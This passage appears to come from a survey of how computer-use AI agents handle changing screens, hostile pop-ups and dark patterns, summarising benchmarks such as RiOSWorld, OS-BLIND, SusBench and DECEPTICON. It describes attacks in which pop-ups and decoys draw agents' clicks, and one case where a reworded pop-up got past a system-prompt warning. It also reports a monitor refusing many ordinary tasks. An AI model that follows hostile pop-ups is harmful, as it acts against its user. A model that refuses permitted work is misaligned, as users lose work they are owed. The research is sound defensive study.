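Xu's simpler check did worse than fixed waits on these web tasks. It compares pixels, so it can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. Something is nearly always changing on a live dashboard, so the check can cancel clicks that would have worked. Li and Shi's method was also at a disadvantage here, because Su and colleagues removed the list of page elements that the method normally supplies. In Li and Shi's own test on all 100 tasks, the complete method, including sound, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 38% to 82%.

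### How many actions were stale

Su and colleagues report that NightWatch reduced stale actions on OSWorld from 17.4% of steps to 8.3%. They counted an action as stale if there was any significant change on the screen between the screenshot and the action, even one unrelated to the target. When they counted only changes around the target, the rate was 1.2% without NightWatch and 0.8% with it.

The stricter figures fit the definition of a stale action more closely, but they can miss cases. Some dialogs block a whole window, including buttons they don't cover, so a click can become invalid even though nothing near it has changed. The true share for ordinary OSWorld tasks is probably closer to 1% than to 17%. It would presumably be higher if a tester opened dialogs on purpose, which nobody did in these runs.

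In a check on recorded screens, NightWatch recognised 183 of 196 settled screens shortly after an action and would have woken the agent too early at 1 of 201 other moments. Su and colleagues give no comparable error rates for interruptions and discarded clicks. Across both benchmarks, there was only one task, on OSWorld, that the ordinary agent solved in all three runs and the agent with NightWatch in none. The opposite happened on two OSWorld tasks and at least one DynaCU-Bench task, the mole game.

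The last check before a click takes about a quarter of a second, and a dialog can still open in that time. If one dialog opens every ten minutes, the chance of this is about 0.04% per click, compared with 1.1% for the full delay between the screenshot and the click. This small risk would remain even if NightWatch detected every dialog present at the check.

### What watching the screen cannot fix

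Restarting the model doesn't make it faster. Of the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, 21 failed in every run, with or without NightWatch, and most of the NightWatch runs on those tasks reached the time limit. The main model needed about nine seconds per step on these tasks, and the screen often changed again before the model had finished. Su and colleagues therefore recommend NightWatch for interfaces that change more slowly than the agent reasons.

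NightWatch also doesn't help the agent understand a dialog. After an interruption, the agent sees the dialog and has to decide what to do, as in D-GARA. An agent that would press "OK" when a program asks whether to discard unsaved work will still do so. On OSWorld, 11 of the 100 tasks failed in every run of both versions, mostly because the agent ended the task itself with a wrong result.

The agent may also misunderstand where the dialog came from. When NightWatch interrupts the model, it deletes the unfinished answer and supplies a new screenshot without explanation. The agent could still mistake the dialog for a result of its own last action, as UI-TARS did with its disappearing windows in AgentHijack. On DynaCU-Bench, a discarded click does produce a message that the screen has changed, which might prevent this mistake.

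NightWatch can react only to changes that appear on the screen. It would not have detected the changed clinic location in the EnvOS test, because the page on the agent's screen stayed the same.

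## Pop-ups designed to make an agent click

An agent that notices a dialog in time still has to decide whether to trust it. In tests of ordinary anomalies, the agent should respond to most dialogs. In AnTrap, for example, Gan and colleagues had the agent's own model write a realistic permission request or notice for whichever app was open. A hostile pop-up can look much the same, but its author is trying to get a click that the user would not want. *LaSM* (2025) points out that even a button labelled only "Confirm" can lead to an advertising page or something worse.

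Researchers therefore build ordinary tests from typical dialogs and attack tests from content that gets clicks. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) searched for decoy icons that would draw an agent's click away from its target. Its published examples include a miss by Claude Sonnet 4.6, though chosen examples can't show how often such misses happen. Scoring for attack tests has to cover harm as well as task completion, as in RealGUINoise.

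### Common disturbances and attacks

Sun and colleagues separate robustness to common disturbances from robustness to attack. In slightly simplified notation, they define the two as averages of

R(x | Cᵢ(S), Cᵢ(O), Cᵢ(T)) for common disturbances

R(x′ | S, O, T) for attacks

R is the reward for completing a task, and Cᵢ is a disturbance that alters the states (S), observations (O) and transitions (T). The task x is ordinary, while x′ is high-risk, such as one that involves illegal behaviour or leaks private data. A high average reward is good under common disturbances but bad under attacks.

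These definitions leave out a hostile pop-up that appears during a harmless task. The attack formula covers dangerous tasks in an unaltered environment. The formula for common disturbances is closer to this case, but it counts only whether the agent completes the task, and it averages over a fixed list of disturbances, while an attacker would pick whichever works best.

Sun and colleagues attribute their definition of attack to earlier work, including the broader benchmark *RiOSWorld* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2025). In 254 of RiOSWorld's 492 tasks, the danger comes from the environment rather than the user's request. The benchmark also has a separate cost function for harm, so an agent that clicks a malicious link and then finishes its task would get a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The reward that Sun and colleagues used for training has no such cost, so the same run would count as a full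 success.

### The 2024 experiment

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) added misleading pop-ups to 50 easy OSWorld tasks and 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks. A pop-up appeared at every step where the screen had room for one. The study tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now far behind the best models.

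The agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps that had one, averaged over the models and set-ups. Task success fell by 47% in relative terms. Averaging the published scores gives a fall from 34.7% to 18.5%, or about 16 percentage points.

Most of that loss came from OSWorld, where success fell from 25.4% to 4.8%, compared with a fall from 53.3% to 45.8% on VisualWebArena. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks take five steps or fewer, and the agents had 30 steps there but only 15 on OSWorld, so they had more steps to spare. Clicking on a pop-up only wasted time, because the software ignored the click. A real pop-up might have opened a malicious site, so the drop in success understates the possible harm.

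Agents clicked the pop-ups because of their content, not just their presence. When Zhang and colleagues left the pop-ups blank, agents clicked them in less than 4% of steps. Blank pop-ups may still have reduced task success. In one OSWorld set-up, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell from 52% to 38% with blank pop-ups and to 8% with the usual ones. But there were only 50 tasks, so the drop to 38% represents just seven tasks.

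The 86% figure also comes from pop-ups whose text related to the user's request, which an attacker would have to know. When the text was a generic alarm or a guess at the request, click rates were on average 61% lower in relative terms. On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o clicked 62.1% of the time when the text matched the request, 8.0% when it was a guess and 1.1% when it was a generic alarm. But GPT-4 Turbo, working from OSWorld screenshots, clicked the generic alarm in 90.0% of steps.

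A simple warning in the system prompt to ignore pop-ups did not help GPT-4 Turbo, whose click rate on OSWorld screenshots went from 93.3% to 95.9%. A warning that also covered on-screen instructions to click lowered the rate to 52.0%, but the agent completed only 6% of the tasks, compared with 18% without pop-ups.

Repeating the warning at every step reduced the clicks further. Zhang and colleagues then slightly reworded the pop-up to get around the warning, and the agent clicked in 10.4% of steps. It clicked at least once in 44% of the tasks, which is the more important figure if an attacker needs only one click.

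### Pop-ups in later safety tests

RiOSWorld has 50 tasks with pop-ups or advertisements, which a separate program opens while the agent is working. The researchers tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, giving them only screenshots. For each run, a language model judged from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent intended to do something risky, and a script checked whether the risky outcome occurred.

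On average, the models showed a risky intention in 90.3% of the pop-up tasks and completed the risky action in 57.2%. GPT-4.1 showed a risky intention in 96.0% of tasks but completed the action in 14.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the intention in 91.8% and completed the action in 83.7%. Llama 3.2 90B completed the action more often than it showed the intention (72.0% against 66.3%), so at least some of its harmful clicks were apparently accidents.

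Yang and colleagues report that these accidents often happened when agents aimed for the cross that closes the pop-up but hit the pop-up itself. Better grounding would prevent these clicks without making the agent more wary of pop-ups. However, an agent that aims for the cross isn't trying to follow the pop-up, so frequent misses are hard to reconcile with an intention rate of 90%. The judge may have counted some attempts to close a pop-up as risky.

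The RiOSWorld rates also don't measure how often agents would click on pop-ups in everyday use, because the researchers favoured tasks that had often led to harm in trial runs.

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested somewhat newer models in April 2026. Their benchmark, OS-BLIND, has 300 tasks with harmless instructions, and 50 of these include pop-ups tailored to the task. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the button that signals trust over the one that signals rejection in at least one of three runs. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 94% of the pop-up tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 44%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed all of them.

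Counting the worst of three runs makes occasional mistakes look more common. If all 50 tasks were equally difficult, a 44% rate over three runs would correspond to about 18% in a single run. But Sonnet's failures were mostly consistent. The share of pop-up tasks it failed in all three runs was 60 percentage points higher than Opus's.

The models' reasoning suggests why. Opus considered where a dialog had come from and concluded that it wasn't a genuine Chrome message, while Sonnet took similar pop-ups for real system dialogs.

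Adding a safety instruction to the system prompt helped Opus more than the other models. Ding and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks of various kinds that Opus had failed in every run. With the instruction, the failure rate fell from 100% to 50% for Opus and from 98% to 84% for Sonnet, but stayed at 100% for the small EvoCUA-8B.

### Designs that also mislead people

Websites also contain dark patterns, which are designs that push people towards choices they didn't intend to make. Examples are a preselected extra charge or a pop-up with a barely visible close button. These designs can also mislead an agent acting for a user, even though they aren't attacks on agents.

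*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites and compared five agents with 29 people in October 2025. The next table shows how often each avoided clicking the offer in a pop-up advertisement and how often each avoided an advertisement disguised as part of the page.

| | Input | Pop-up avoided (%) | Disguised ad avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | Screenshot and page code | 100.0 | 69.0 |
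| Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Screenshot and page code | 96.6 | 45.2 |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot and page code | 93.1 | 46.7 |
| Anthropic's agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | Screenshot only | 65.5 | 83.9 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | Screenshot only | 65.5 | 83.9 |
| People | Screen | 86.2 | 60.0 |

Two of the agents use Claude Sonnet 4, so their different inputs may explain part of the difference in results. The page's code can reveal a close button that is hard to see. But the agents that saw only the screenshot did better on disguised advertisements, where Browser Use sometimes marked the button but left out the small "Advertisement" label next to it. The pop-up percentages are consistent with about 29 tasks per agent, and none of the differences between agents was significant after Guo and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

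Across all nine types of dark pattern, the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3% of the patterns, about the same as people, who avoided 67.5%.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, December 2025) found agents much easier to mislead than people. On 600 tasks with generated web pages, dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time, on o3 with Browser Use 59.6%, on GPT-5 70.8% and on GPT-4o 78.5%. Without the patterns, the same agents completed nearly every task.

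How the pages were built may partly explain this. After an agent tried each generated page, its results were used for one round of changes that made the pattern harder to resist. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on 100 saved real pages the patterns worked on agents 55.0% to 71.4% of the time, compared with 33.4% for people.

An agent can also close a pop-up and still act on its message later. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to buy the best air fryer on a site where a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular one. With a small reasoning budget, it closed the pop-up, disregarded it as marketing, and chose another product. With a large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised air fryer. A test that checks only whether the agent closed the pop-up would score both runs as successes.

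### Handling dialogs and distrusting them

Training an agent to deal with every dialog could make it easier to exploit. For example, some of D-GARA's dialogs offer only an "Install Now" button. Rewarding an agent for getting past them would teach it to accept software that the user did not request, which is what some attackers want.

So far this is only an argument. A direct test would be to train a model on ordinary dialogs and measure how often it clicks on hostile ones before and after training. None of the studies described here did this, but several provide indirect evidence.

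The closest study is *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee et al., October 2025). Its test bed, TrickyArena, has four websites on which researchers can switch dark patterns on and off. Six agents, all running on GPT-4o, fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. The table shows how their runs ended, in percent.

| Agent | Completed, fell for it | Completed, avoided it | Failed, fell for it | Failed, avoided it |
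|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 46.2 | 13.6 | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| Skyvern | 40.5 | 15.9 | 31.8 | 11.7 |
| DoBrowser | 29.5 | 16.3 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| Agent-E | 8.3 | 21.6 | 3.8 | 66.3 |
| WebArena | 5.0 | 17.9 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| VisualWebArena | 5.7 | 12.9 | 25.8 | 55.7 |

BrowserUse and Skyvern completed the most tasks and also fell for the most dark patterns. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that these agents clear obstacles quickly, even if that means accepting whatever a pop-up offers. The weaker agents often avoided dark patterns by accident. In recordings of 50 runs in which they failed the task but avoided the pattern, the agent had usually got stuck or given up before the pattern could take effect.

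The weaker agents also fell for the pattern less often in the runs they completed, so getting stuck doesn't fully explain their lower rates. BrowserUse fell for it in 77% of its completed runs and Agent-E in 28%. But Agent-E may have completed mainly tasks in which the pattern was easy to ignore, such as an advertisement at the edge of the page. With only six agents, many other differences between them could also be responsible.

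Ersoy and colleagues also made one subscription pop-up harder for software to read, for instance by replacing the text on its buttons with images. The agents that had fallen for the original version fell for this one less often, but they also completed fewer tasks. Understanding the pop-up seems to have helped them both get past it and accept its offer.

DECEPTICON's results for models of different sizes are weaker evidence than they first appear. As Qwen2.5-VL grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the share of runs in which a dark pattern worked rose from 38.5% to 73.7%, but task success also rose, from 11.7% to 38.6%. The smallest model neither completed the task nor fell for the pattern in at least about half of its runs, so some of its apparent resistance was probably a failure to do the task. The same caveat applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell for more patterns when it had more room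 to reason. More reasoning made little difference for o3.

The OS-BLIND results suggest the opposite, since Opus, the more capable of the two Claude models, fell for far fewer pop-ups. A capable agent can evidently learn to question where a dialog came from. But differences in training may matter as much as general ability, and two models are too few to separate the two effects.

An overly distrustful agent avoids many pop-ups but refuses ordinary work, which makes it less useful. In OS-BLIND, a monitoring system called MirrorGuard cut EvoCUA-8B's failure rate from 100% to 24% on the 50 tasks that Opus had always failed. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks.

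Guo and colleagues recommend rewarding agents during training for avoiding manipulative designs and following the user's intentions, as well as for completing tasks. For pop-ups, this would mean training on a mix of ordinary and hostile dialogs and penalizing harmful clicks even when the agent finishes the task. The agent could not then earn the full reward by accepting every dialog or by rejecting every one.
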